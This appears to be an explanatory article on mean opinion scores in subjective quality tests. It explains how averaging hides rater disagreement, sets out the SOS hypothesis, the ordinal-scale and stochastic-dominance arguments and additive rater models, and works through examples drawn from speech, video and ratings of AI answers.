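# Mean ratings and rating distributions: how averaging hides disagreement between raters, and what changes when the whole distribution is modelled

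## Mean opinion scores and the ratings behind them

A mean opinion score (MOS) is the arithmetic mean of the ratings a panel gives one item, such as a speech clip, a picture, a video or an answer from an AI system. The usual scale has five points, from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Engineers and researchers use these scores to compare systems and to check programs that estimate quality without human raters. The score does not show how much the raters agreed. Ten people who all choose 3 and ten people who split evenly between 1 and 5 give an item the same MOS. Some researchers therefore work with the rating distribution, meaning the share of raters who choose each point of the scale, and treat the mean as one summary of it.

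### How a rating test works

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes standard procedures, called recommendations, for these tests. Recommendation BT.500-15, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023), sets out the whole process for pictures.

The experimenter first picks test material that covers the full range of quality under study, then recruits at least 15 observers. Exploratory work may use a smaller panel, but the experimenter should then call the study "informal". The panel must exclude anyone closely involved in developing the system. The observers take eyesight and colour vision tests, hear an explanation of the scale, and practise on images that do not appear in the test itself.

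A session lasts half an hour at most. The first five or so presentations let observers' opinions settle, and the experimenter discards those ratings. The rest come in random order, sometimes with repeats to check whether an observer is consistent. In a typical trial, the observer sees a grey screen for 3 seconds, the test image for 10 and grey again for 10, and picks one of five grades: excellent, good, fair, poor or bad. In a second version of the scale, the observer rates damage to the picture instead, from "imperceptible" (5) to "very annoying" (1).

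The experimenter then averages the grades for each presentation and computes a 95% confidence interval around the mean. For small panels of non-experts, there is also a rule for removing unreliable observers. It counts how often each person's score falls far from the panel's mean, which for roughly bell-shaped ratings means two standard deviations or more. The rule excludes an observer if more than 5% of their scores are that far out and those scores are split about evenly above and below the mean. This removes erratic observers but keeps anyone whose outlying scores are all harsh, so their disagreement with the panel stays in the data.

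The ITU notes that the five-grade method "yields a distribution of judgements across scale categories" for each test condition. The ITU requires experimenters to publish the mean and its confidence interval, along with details such as the number and type of observers, but not the distribution. It also warns against reading most such scores in absolute terms, because they shift with the range of quality in the test.

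### The recommendations in force

BT.500-15, which ITU lists as in force, is one of several current documents. ITU's *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), known as P.800, is still the basic text for telephone speech. Its companion, ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021), known as P.808, covers tests in which people recruited online listen at home on their own devices. ITU describes these tests as a complement to laboratory tests.

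The video recommendation changed most recently. ITU approved a new edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), on 29 July 2026 and lists it as in force in a prepublished version. It covers the quality of video, of audio and of the two together. ITU deleted an older recommendation, P.913, *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality* (2021), on 2 February 2024, after moving its content into an earlier edition of P.910.

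ITU's P.800.1 (2016) gives different names to scores from human panels and scores from models, because people call both "MOS". ITU's P.800.2, *Mean opinion score interpretation and reporting* (2016), lists the minimum information that should accompany a MOS so that readers can interpret it.

### Where the scores are used now

Research on synthetic speech depends on the MOS more than most fields do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it the dominant protocol for judging how good generated speech sounds, but complain that scores now cluster near the top of the scale. In a typical recent test, reported in *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations* (2026), fifteen native Japanese speakers each rated the naturalness of all 656 samples, and the researchers averaged the fifteen ratings of each sample. Natural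 speech scored 3.49, and heavily clipped speech, in which the peaks of the sound wave are cut off, scored 1.12. Taken literally, the scale's labels would put natural speech between "fair" and "good", which illustrates the ITU's warning about reading scores as absolute.

Image ratings can measure properties other than quality. *ScoreDial* (2026) tests a method for adjusting how a generated object looks. Fifteen raters judged 40 AI-generated pictures of tyres on a five-point scale of how slippery the tyres looked, and 40 pictures of soap on a seven-point scale of translucency. The analysis used the mean rating.

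Video tests vary more in how they collect ratings. *TREND-10K* (2026) used the same instructions for videos made by ordinary users and videos made by AI. The instructions defined 3 as "medium/acceptable" and reserved 1 and 5 for very clear cases. Such instructions probably pull ratings towards the middle, so the spread of ratings depends partly on the wording of the test. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Assessment for AI-Generated Human-Centric Videos* (2026) used 33 raters in a controlled laboratory, each of whom first had to pass a trial round of 15 videos or pairs of videos. *Avatar V* (2026) compares its own video generator with competitors including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling O3 Pro, using at least two trained raters per video. It and the 33-rater study both report their scores as a MOS to two decimal places. *Learning QoE from Packet-Level Measurements in Encrypted Video Conferencing Traffic*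 (2026) cites ITU guidance of at least 24 people per condition in a laboratory and 35 outside one.

People also rate written material on graded scales. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) uses graded ratings of inappropriate language, but the researchers want to predict the disagreement between raters rather than average it away.

### Definitions

Suppose $R$ raters each rate the same item on a scale with points $k = 1, \dots, 5$, and let $U_i$ be the rating from rater $i$. *Formal Definition of QoE Metrics* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard definitions (QoE stands for quality of experience).

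The **rating distribution** is the set of shares $f_1, \dots, f_5$, where $f_k$ is the share of the whole population of possible raters who would choose point $k$. Nobody observes it directly. What a test produces is the **observed histogram**, the shares in the actual panel:

$$\hat f_k = \frac{\text{number of raters who chose } k}{R}$$

The **MOS** is the average of the ratings, which equals the average of the scale points weighted by the histogram:

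$$\text{MOS} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} U_i = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,\hat f_k$$

The mean opinion score estimates the population mean $\mu = \sum_k k f_k$. Both means treat the labels as equally spaced numbers, so the step from bad to poor counts the same as the step from good to excellent. That assumption is disputable.

The **rating variance** measures how far individual ratings lie from the mean:

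$$\sigma^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (k-\mu)^2 f_k$$

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation of opinion scores (SOS). A panel's variance comes from the same formula, using the MOS and the observed histogram, which is equivalent to dividing the summed squared differences by $R$. Many researchers divide by $R-1$ instead, because the variance in a small panel tends to be lower than in the population. This raises the result by about 1% with a hundred raters and by a third with four.

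The SOS is easy to mix up with the standard error of the mean, which measures how far the MOS would typically move if the experimenter repeated the test with a fresh panel. The link between them takes one step. If raters judge independently, the variance of the sum of their ratings is $R\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $R$ to get the mean divides the variance by $R^2$, leaving

$$\text{Var}(\text{MOS}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{R}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{R}}$$

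As the panel grows, the standard error shrinks towards zero, while the SOS settles at the true spread of opinion in the population. Hoßfeld and colleagues explicitly warn against confusing the two. A narrow confidence interval means that the experimenter has estimated the average precisely, but the raters may still disagree strongly.

How we describe the spread of votes depends on what we think raters are measuring. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, take it as an axiom that each file has a true quality and that the mean vote converges to it as votes accumulate. On that view, the variance is noise around the true quality. They point out that raters generally use the whole scale, so votes for a file with a true quality of 3.3 are not limited to 3 and 4. The formula for the standard error also holds if there is no true quality and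 the mean is only the centre of a set of differing opinions.

### Three clips with the same mean

Ten raters score three clips. Everyone gives clip A a 3. Clip B gets two ratings at each point of the scale. Clip C gets five 1s and five 5s. The variances below use a divisor of ten, and the standard errors are based on the assumption that ratings in the population have the same proportions as the panel's.

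| | Clip A | Clip B | Clip C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 5 |
| MOS | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Rating variance | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| SOS | 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Share rating 4 or 5 | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Standard error, 10 raters | 0 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Standard error, 1,000 raters | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With a thousand raters, the MOS of clip C would be estimated precisely, at 3 give or take about 0.12, even though nobody rated the clip 3.

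Different histograms often share a mean, as those of the three clips do. Ten ratings on a five-point scale can form 1,001 different histograms but only 41 different means, and 55 of those histograms have a mean of 3. Knowing the variance as well narrows the possibilities but can still leave more than one. Three 1s, two 3s, four 4s and a 5 have a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, like clip B, yet half of those raters chose 4 or 5.

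The mean limits how much raters can disagree. Hoßfeld and colleagues give the largest possible SOS for each MOS, which on a scale from 1 to 5 corresponds to a variance of $(\text{MOS}-1)(5-\text{MOS})$. This maximum is 4 at the midpoint, where clip C's raters are as divided as a panel can be, and falls to zero at either end of the scale. *Avatar V* reports a score of 4.98 for its own system on preserving a person's identity, which allows a variance of at most 0.08 because nearly everyone must have chosen 5. Veo 3.1's score of 3.88 for natural motion allows a variance of up to about 3.2.

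Telephone companies have long planned around the percentage of customers who would call a connection "good or better" or "poor or worse". A planning tool called the E-model, which Hoßfeld and colleagues describe, converts between these percentages and the MOS using relationships fitted to test data mostly from the 1970s and 1980s. It converts a MOS of 3 to 45% good or better and 21% poor or worse. Clips A, B and C all have a MOS of 3, so a conversion from the mean alone gives them the same percentages, but the true figure for both categories is 0% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C. The conversion may work tolerably for average telephone calls, where ratings tend to spread in a familiar way.

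### Two real answers

Real ratings show the same pattern in milder form. For *ORCA*, Sedláček, Barahona and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of AI models' answers to questions about sound recordings, to train a model that predicts how such ratings spread. The raters were 37 volunteers at a speech research workshop, plus the researchers. They read the question, a reference answer with a short explanation, and the AI's answer, and could play the recording if the text was not enough. They then scored the correctness of the AI's answer from 1 to 5. Most answers got only two or three ratings. The paper opens with two answers that got more.

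One question asked which instruments feature prominently in a piece of music. The reference answer was trumpets, trombones and tubas, and the AI named the trumpets and trombones. Five raters gave the AI's answer 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The other question asked what creates a humorous contrast in a recording of a furious drum solo. The reference answer was the contrast between the instrument and the genre. The AI answered that it was the contrast between serious music and a clown's antics, and four raters gave this answer 1, 3, 3 and 5.

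The means are 3.4 and 3.0. The variances are 0.3 and 2.7 when dividing by $R-1$, as Sedláček and colleagues do in their figure (their text gives 0.4 for the first), or 0.24 and 2.0 when dividing by $R$, as in the table above. The first panel agreed about as closely as it could, because whole-number ratings with a mean of 3.4 have a variance of at least 0.24, which occurs when some raters choose 3 and the rest choose 4. The second answer has the same mean and variance as clip B.

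The missing tuba's mean rating is 0.4 of a point higher than the imaginary clown's. The standard errors are about 0.24 and 0.82, so a different handful of raters might easily have reversed the order.

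## Arguments for and against reporting only the mean

More raters would settle which of those two answers has the higher mean, but the objections to reporting only the mean apply to panels of any size. One objection is that averaging discards information, and another is that it treats an ordered list of words as evenly spaced numbers. A third is that people who run telephone, video and web services often need to know how many users are unhappy, which the mean doesn't show.

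### Information lost in averaging

One argument against reporting only the mean is that it loses information. Very different sets of ratings can have the same mean, as clips A, B and C show, and some of those differences matter to people reading the result. Reporting the standard deviation as well does not solve the problem. *QoE beyond the MOS* (Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues, 2016) shows four distributions with the same mean and standard deviation but different medians.

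Defenders of the mean can accept that it may hide disagreement and still argue that this matters little in practice, because raters rarely split evenly between 1 and 5. If the spread of real ratings follows from their mean, readers can work it out for themselves, and reporting it adds little. Hoßfeld and colleagues expressed this idea as a formula in 2011 and called it the SOS hypothesis.

The formula starts from the largest variance that a given mean allows. Any rating $U$ between 1 and 5 satisfies $(U-1)(5-U) \ge 0$, because neither bracket is negative. Multiplying out gives $U^2 \le 6U - 5$. Averaging both sides over the panel, with $m$ for the MOS, shows that the mean of the squared ratings is at most $6m - 5$. The variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, so

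$$\text{variance} \le 6m - 5 - m^2 = (m-1)(5-m)$$

The two sides are equal only when every rating is a 1 or a 5. According to the SOS hypothesis, every item in a study has about the same fraction $a$ of this maximum:

$$\text{variance} = a\,(m-1)(5-m)$$

At a MOS of 3, the maximum variance is 4, so $a$ is 0 for clip A, 0.5 for clip B and 1 for clip C. No single value of $a$ would fit a study containing all three.

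To estimate $a$, a researcher fits a curve to the MOS and variance of every item by least squares. If $g_i$ is the largest variance that item $i$ could have and $v_i$ is its actual variance, then $a = \sum g_i v_i / \sum g_i^2$. Renumbering the scale to run from 0 to 100, for example, doesn't change $a$, because it multiplies the actual and maximum variances by the same factor. Researchers can therefore compare studies that used different scales, and *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) treats $a$ as a measure of an experiment's precision.

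Hoßfeld and colleagues fitted it to several existing studies. The last column gives the standard deviation each value implies at a MOS of 3.

| What people rated | Raters | Scale | Fitted $a$ | Implied SOS at MOS 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages that loaded at different speeds | 72 | Five points | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| Speech | 20 | Five points | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| The same speech, same raters | 20 | Continuous | 0.12 | 0.70 |
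| Video with lost data packets | 40 | Continuous | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The same people rated the same speech on both scales, so the change of scale alone roughly halved $a$. A continuous scale lets people place a rating between two labels, which may explain the difference. But in an earlier study, where people rated the attractiveness of images, both kinds of scale gave similar values.

Pieper and Voran cite a median $a$ of 0.24 for 28 data sets from many applications, and 0.15 for six sets of image ratings. Some audio studies have much higher values. *Perceptual Evaluation on Audio-visual Dataset of 360 Content* (2022) gives a range of 0.269 to 0.590. At the top of that range, the standard deviation at a MOS of 3 would be 1.54, more than twice the figure for video in the table. Recovering the spread from the mean therefore requires an $a$ from similar material on a similar scale, and someone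 must already have published the spread of those ratings.

The typical value of $a$, about 0.25, can be explained with coin tosses. Suppose each rater tosses four biased coins and gives one point plus one more for each head. If each coin's chance of heads is $(m-1)/4$, the ratings have a mean of $m$ and exactly a quarter of the maximum variance. Pieper and Voran propose this binomial distribution as a model of real votes, so that the whole distribution can be calculated from the mean. For a MOS of 3, the shares for ratings from 1 to 5 are about 6%, 25%, 38%, 25% and 6%. The model is roughly right, although real votes were less spread out than it implies in 17 of the 18 tests they checked. They suggest that people save "bad" and "excellent" for extreme cases. *From QoS Distributions to QoE Distributions* (2020) instead uses the MOS and $a$ to set the shape of a beta distribution, a flexible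 curve over a bounded range.

All this weakens the argument from lost information for typical items, but not for unusual ones. In the speech study, the five-point curve predicts a variance of 0.90 at a MOS of 2.70, but one version of the speech with that MOS had a variance of 1.80. Twenty raters give only a rough estimate of a variance, and this was the largest spread among 86 versions, so chance probably explains part of the gap. The two AI answers about music differ even more, with an $a$ of 0.06 for the one that left out the tuba and 0.5 for the one about the clown, though both panels were tiny. A formula that assigns the same variance to every item with the same mean can't help a reader find contested items.

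### Unequal steps on the scale

The ratings "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent" form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but do not specify the distances between them. Researchers have argued about averaging such ratings since the middle of the twentieth century. The psychologist S. S. Stevens held that an order is enough to justify using medians and percentiles, but that means and standard deviations require equal intervals.

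Seufert's *Statistical methods and models based on quality of experience distributions* (2020) applies this view to the MOS. If ratings contain only an order, any increasing set of numbers represents them as well as 1 to 5 does. The comparison between two means can depend on which set the researcher chooses, so a difference in MOS may come from the numbering and not from the raters' opinions. Percentages are a worse problem, because the same 100% improvement moves a rating from "bad" (1) to "poor" (2) but from "poor" to "good" (4).

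There is some direct evidence that the steps are unequal. In one study Seufert reviews, participants reported larger steps near the ends of a seven-point scale than in the middle. The steps may also differ from person to person, in which case no single renumbering would be right for everyone.

The choice of summary statistic can change which system wins. Suppose all of system X's raters choose 3, while 60% of system Y's raters choose 2 and 40% choose 5. Y has the higher mean (3.2 against 3), but X has the higher median (3 against 2).

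| Value of bad, poor, fair, good, excellent | Mean of X | Mean of Y | Higher mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | Y |
| 1, 2, 3.5, 4.5, 5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | X |

Both sets of values keep the labels in order. Y has the higher mean if "fair" lies less than 40% of the way from "poor" to "excellent", and X does if it lies further along. With even spacing, "fair" is a third of the way along, so moving it from 3 to 3.3 would be enough to give X the higher mean.

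### Comparisons that hold for any spacing

Some comparisons avoid this problem. In *Fundamental Advantages of Considering Quality of Experience Distributions over Mean Opinion Scores*, Seufert (2019) identifies them using first-order stochastic dominance, a concept from decision theory. Let $C_k$ be the share of raters who chose point $k$ or lower. System B dominates system A in this sense if B's $C_k$ is no larger than A's at every point of the scale.

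To see why this rules out reversals, give the five labels any increasing values $v_1, \dots, v_5$. Start every rater at $v_1$, then add each step up the scale for the share of raters who climb it:

$$\text{mean} = v_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{4} (v_{k+1}-v_k)(1-C_k)$$

Subtracting A's mean from B's leaves

$$\text{mean}_B - \text{mean}_A = \sum_{k=1}^{4} (v_{k+1}-v_k)(C_k^A - C_k^B)$$

Every step $v_{k+1}-v_k$ is positive. If B dominates, no term in the sum is negative, so B's mean is at least as high as A's whatever the spacing. If neither system dominates, some terms are positive and others negative, and making one step large enough can make the sum positive or negative, depending on which step it is. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, because none of X's raters chose "poor" or lower, compared with 60% of Y's, but all of X's raters chose "fair" or lower, compared with 60% of Y's.

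Seufert applies the test to ratings of 30-second videos that froze for four seconds at a time. Videos with one freeze (MOS 2.79) and with two (MOS 2.39) both dominate those with five or six (MOS 1.49). Neither of the first two dominates the other, because a slightly larger share of raters called the video "bad" after one freeze (13 of 68, or 19.1%) than after two (11 of 62, or 17.7%). At every other point on the scale, one freeze does better. The step from "bad" to "poor" would have to be about 30 times as large as each of the others to reverse the order of the means. With panels this small, the difference of 1.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

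So comparing two means does not require the points on the rating scale to be equally spaced. It is enough that no plausible spacing would change which mean is higher, and checking this requires both histograms, not just the means.

*Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) argues that switching to tests that use only the ranks of the ratings, as is often recommended, misses the deeper problem. In its invented example, 100 Marines and 100 college students report how often they feel sad. The students' average is higher, and a rank test also indicates that they are sadder. But more Marines than students answer "always" (30 against 20), and more also answer "never" (40 against 5). The paper recommends comparing averages only after checking that one distribution dominates the other.

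That rule is stricter than the worry about spacing requires. In their example, the step from "often" to "always" would have to be nearly ten times as large as each of the other steps for the Marines to have the higher mean. Here the average mainly hides the group of Marines who are always sad, which is again the problem of lost information.

### How well standard tests hold up

A more practical reply is to check how often the usual statistics give wrong results, setting aside what the numbers mean. In *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, Norman (2010) defends using these statistics on rating scales, and many of the experiments in Seufert's review support this position. When researchers renumbered ordinal data without changing its order, the t-test (which compares two means), analysis of variance (which compares several) and correlations all performed well.

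Those results have limits, some relevant to quality ratings. According to an early paper, a test can still work when one assumption is broken but fail when two or more are broken together. In one simulation, discrete ratings correlated well with continuous ratings when the underlying distribution was symmetrical, but poorly when it was skewed. Tests also perform worse when many ratings pile up at one end of the scale. This may apply to synthetic speech, as Yang, Wang and colleagues complain that its scores now cluster near the top.

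A pile-up of ratings at one end of the scale can even reverse the order of two systems' means, as Liddell and Kruschke show in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (2018). In their model, each rater has an opinion on a continuous hidden scale, and thresholds divide that scale into the five ratings. Suppose the thresholds are at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and opinions are normally distributed, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for system P, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 for system Q. P then has a MOS of 4.48 and Q has 4.23, even though people like Q more on average. This happens because every opinion above 4.5 becomes a 5, however favourable it is, while low opinions of Q still lower its score.

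Liddell and Kruschke also found false alarms, in which equal opinions produce different means, and misses, in which different opinions produce equal means. Averaging several ordinal ratings did not remove these errors, and there is no sure way to detect them while treating the ratings as ordinary numbers. They recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the hidden bell curves and thresholds from the number of ratings at each point on the scale. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for fitting them.

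These models also assume that opinions follow a bell curve on a particular hidden scale. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, so the conclusion that people prefer Q depends on that assumption. Stretching the lower part of the scale would reverse the conclusion again. Dominance does not depend on the hidden scale, so it seems better to check for dominance first.

### Decisions that depend on a share of users

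A service provider loses customers one at a time. Someone whose calls keep breaking up may leave, however good other people's calls are. A provider that wants 95% of its users to be satisfied has to know what share of them are, and the mean does not determine that share. Hoßfeld and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the good-or-better and poor-or-worse shares, along with two other figures that also come straight from the histogram:

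- **Acceptability** is the share of raters who choose a threshold set by the provider, or anything above it. With a threshold of 3, it is 100% for clip A, 60% for clip B and 50% for clip C.
- **A quantile** is the lowest point of the scale at which the share of raters at or below it reaches a given level. If the 10% quantile is 1, at least a tenth of raters chose "bad".

None of these figures depends on the spacing of the scale, so they also avoid the ordinal objection.

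Individual ratings can differ widely from the mean. In the speech study, some versions had a MOS above 3 although about 30% of raters rated them poor or bad. Even at a MOS of around 4, only about 80% of raters chose good or excellent. In the web study, one page had a MOS of 2.90 and a 10% quantile of 1. Another had a MOS of 2.14 but a 90% quantile of 4, so more than a tenth of raters rated it good or excellent.

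Since the share of happy users generally rises with the MOS, a provider could try to estimate that share from the MOS, as telephone planners do with the E-model. On the five-point speech ratings, the E-model overstated the good-or-better share by up to 17 percentage points and understated the poor-or-worse share by up to 14. A conversion fitted to newer ratings would probably be more accurate, but fitting it requires the rating distributions, which a mean-only report omits.

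Even the full histogram is not enough for some decisions. In another study that Hoßfeld and colleagues analyse, 32 people did tasks on websites at different network speeds, such as finding three recipes they would like to cook. They rated the quality and also said whether they would accept it. One condition had a MOS of only 1.09, but 27% of users accepted it. Slow pages are annoying, but people could still find their recipes. Acceptance and the MOS correlated at 0.93, so the ratings were a good guide overall, but a provider that needs to know about acceptance should ask about it directly.

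One argument for reporting only the mean is that a provider can calculate the overall mean rating of its service without the rating distributions. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2019) prove in *Fundamental Relationships for Deriving QoE in Systems* that the expected rating across a whole service equals the average of the mean opinion scores (MOS) for each loading time, weighted by how often each loading time occurs. The provider has to average the scores rather than the loading times. In the paper's web example, on a scale from 0 to 4, the MOS after $t$ seconds is $4e^{-0.25t}$. If half of all visits load instantly and half take 8 seconds, the overall mean is about 2.3, but the MOS at the average loading time of 4 seconds is about 1.5.

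The share of good-or-better ratings averages across visits in the same way, but the provider must know that share for each loading time and cannot calculate it from the MOS values. The mean is most useful to people who want a single simple indicator, for example to compare video compression methods or monitor a network.

### The case for a true quality

Pieper and Voran offer a more fundamental defence of the mean. They take it as an axiom that votes average to a file's true quality, $Y$. If this holds and raters vote independently, the mean is the right target, and the spread of votes only determines how far a panel's mean is likely to be from $Y$ and how closely any program can match the panel. The average vote variance across their 18 tests was 0.64, which would give a panel of 24 people a standard error of about 0.16.

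Suppose some raters are harsh and others generous, so that rater $j$'s votes average $Y + \delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ is that person's bias. If the biases average to zero across the population, the MOS still converges to $Y$, and the biases only add to the variance.

The case for reporting only the mean is even stronger under the binomial model, in which a file's true quality determines the whole distribution of votes. Two panels of the same size with the same mean then provide the same evidence about the file's quality, even if one panel's votes are more spread out. Statisticians call the mean a sufficient statistic in this situation. Publishing the histogram would only help readers check the model.

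Some researchers build data sets on the view that each item has one true score. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Banding Artifacts on Compressed Videos* (2025) uses a method called SUREAL, which models each rating as a true quality score plus noise. SUREAL estimates each rater's bias and inconsistency, and how ambiguous each video's content is. The paper takes the estimated quality scores as the ground truth, so even a video with very ambiguous content gets a single score.

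The weak point is the assumption that votes average to a true quality. Pieper and Voran call it "the bedrock of all subjective tests", but ratings alone can hardly confirm it, because the mean settles as the panel grows no matter how the raters vote. For clip C it settles at 3, which doesn't show that the clip's true quality is 3. The assumption is also hard to satisfy at the ends of the scale. If a file's true quality is 5, its votes average to 5 only if everyone votes 5, because nobody can vote 6 to offset a lower vote.

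The idea that each item has a true quality is more plausible when raters share a standard, as they probably do for clipped speech or video with missing data. It is less plausible when people judge whether a comment is offensive. Supporters of perspectivism, who want to keep raters' differing labels, reject the idea for such judgments.

An item that divides one panel after another would be evidence against the binomial model, in which items of equal quality have equal spread. It would not refute the looser claim that spread is error, because some material may be hard to judge. Asking the same people to rate the items again would help distinguish error from real disagreement, since random error should change from one occasion to the next and a general bias should affect all of a person's ratings. If someone gives one item a 1 every time but rates the others much as everyone else does, that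 person probably has a real opinion about the item.

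## Why raters disagree

Raters disagree because of slips and settled opinions, but also because some people rate everything generously or harshly and some items are unclear or faulty. One item's ratings are rarely enough to identify the cause. In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), four people rated how close in meaning two questions are: "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" On a scale from −5 to 5, they answered −3, −1, 4 and 5. The two who gave high ratings may have missed the word "craft", or they may have noticed it and thought it made little difference.

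| Source of spread | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Slips and instability | The same person rates the same item differently on another occasion |
| Leniency or severity | One person's ratings are above or below the panel's on most items |
| Ambiguous or faulty item | Many raters are inconsistent on that item, or they report a fault in it |
| Lasting differences of taste, perception or values | One person keeps departing from the panel on the same items, by more than general leniency explains |

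### The additive rater model

Researchers who study video quality often describe a rating as a sum. In the version proposed by Janowski and Pinson (2015), in *The Accuracy of Subjects in a Quality Experiment*, the rating that person $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $r$ is

$$U_{ijr} = q_j + b_i + e_{ijr}$$

Here $q_j$ is the item's true quality, $b_i$ is the rater's bias (positive if lenient, negative if harsh) and $e_{ijr}$ is a random error that averages zero. The typical size of the error depends on the rater and the item. Some raters are less consistent than others, and a video whose quality changes partway through is harder to score than a steady one.

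Suppose raters' biases have a standard deviation of 0.4 and each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7. The variance of the ratings of one item is then $0.4^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.65$, close to the average of 0.64 in Pieper and Voran's tests. If the same people rate the item again, each person's bias cancels out of the difference between their two ratings, leaving only the two errors. The differences therefore have a variance of $2 \times 0.7^2 = 0.98$. Half of that is the error variance, 0.49, which leaves 0.16 of the original 0.65 for bias.

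A rater's bias can only be measured relative to the other raters, because adding half a point to every item's quality and subtracting it from every rater's bias would leave all the ratings unchanged. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, therefore assume that the biases average zero. If the whole panel is harsh, the model's estimates of the items' quality will be too low.

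Li and colleagues describe an ITU procedure that estimates each rater's bias by averaging the ratings of each item, subtracting those averages from the rater's own ratings, and taking the mean of the differences. A rater who gives 2, 3 and 4 to items that average 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 has a bias of −0.5, so the experimenter adds half a point to each of their ratings. Li and colleagues repeat these steps until the estimates settle. They also weight each rater by the inverse of their error variance, so a rater whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 counts four times as much as one whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. This reduces the influence of erratic raters without removing them.

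Their model leaves out the item's effect on the error. *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016) presents an earlier, more complex model that also estimates how ambiguous each video's content is. Neither model accounts for people's tendency to agree at the ends of the scale. *A Scoring Model Considering the Variability of Subjects' Characteristics in Subjective Experiments* (Fotio Tiotsop, Servetti and Masala, 2023) sets the bias to zero for items whose quality $q_j$ is below 2 or above 4. It also makes the standard deviation of the error proportional to $(q_j-1)(5-q_j)$, so it falls to zero at 1 and 5.

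None of these models has a term for someone who dislikes one particular item. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, add one for how a person interprets a given item. Adapted to numerical ratings, the model becomes

$$U_{ijr} = q_j + b_i + d_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is person $i$'s lasting opinion of item $j$, over and above their general leniency. If each person rates each item once, $d_{ij}$ and $e_{ijr}$ always appear added together, so separating them takes repeat ratings.

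The extra term also limits Janowski and Pinson's conclusion that one person rating each item several times can partly replace several people. Repetition averages out that person's errors, but not their bias or their opinions of particular items. The substitution is therefore safer for faults that everyone sees in much the same way than for matters of taste.

### How well people repeat their own ratings

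Janowski and Pinson had 28 people rate 110 eight-second video clips over three sessions. Some clips appeared three or six times, and the raters did not know about the repeats. No rater reproduced all their earlier scores, not even a visiting researcher who had been told to be as consistent as possible. Janowski and Pinson conclude that the random part of a person's ratings spans about half the scale.

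People also make errors when there is a right answer. In an American video test from the mid-1990s that Janowski and Pinson review, raters sometimes saw the same undamaged video twice and judged how much worse the second showing was. In 19 of about 900 cases (2%), they called the non-existent damage at least "slightly annoying". All 19 cases involved three of the 25 scenes, so even apparent errors can depend on the item. One of these scenes showed a circuit diagram whose thin black lines sometimes seemed to shimmer on the screens of the time, so raters may have noticed a real flaw only on the second viewing.

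The same test shows why removing inconsistent raters can make results less precise. Screening for repeatability and eyesight would have cut the panel from 114 people to 90, but the standard error was smaller with all 114 because the extra ratings reduced it more than their noise increased it.

In *Response Instability in User Experience Questionnaires*, Schrepp and Thomaschewski (2024) asked 67 students to rate familiar products such as Netflix, Spotify and the teaching platform Moodle, and to rate them again about 15 days later. They excluded eight pairs of evaluations in which the student reported a fundamental change of opinion, which left 132 pairs. Depending on the question, only 33% to 61% of the answers were the same both times. The average ratings hardly changed, because increases and decreases roughly balanced.

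This is reassuring for a provider that only wants the mean, but it means that part of the spread in the ratings is error rather than disagreement between raters. On the four questions with a five-point scale, the changes between the two occasions had a standard deviation of 0.83. Schrepp and Thomaschewski compare this with the spread of the ratings, which overstates the instability, because a change includes the errors from both occasions. Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a standard deviation of 0.59 for the error on one occasion. The error variance is then 0.34, about 40% of the ratings' average variance of 0.86.

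The other 60% includes real differences between the six products, so the unstable share among people rating the same product is probably higher than 40%. But the students rated from memory, and Schrepp and Thomaschewski expect ratings given straight after using a product to be much steadier, so the 40% may not apply to a clip that someone has just heard.

A person's taste in pictures also fluctuates. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people in their twenties rated the beauty of 300 photographs from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. An AI system interviewed them about their preferences, trained on most of their ratings, and predicted their ratings of 45 photographs it had not trained on, with an average error of 0.549 points. When the same people rated those 45 photographs again at least two weeks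 later, their new ratings differed from their old ones by more than the system's predictions did.

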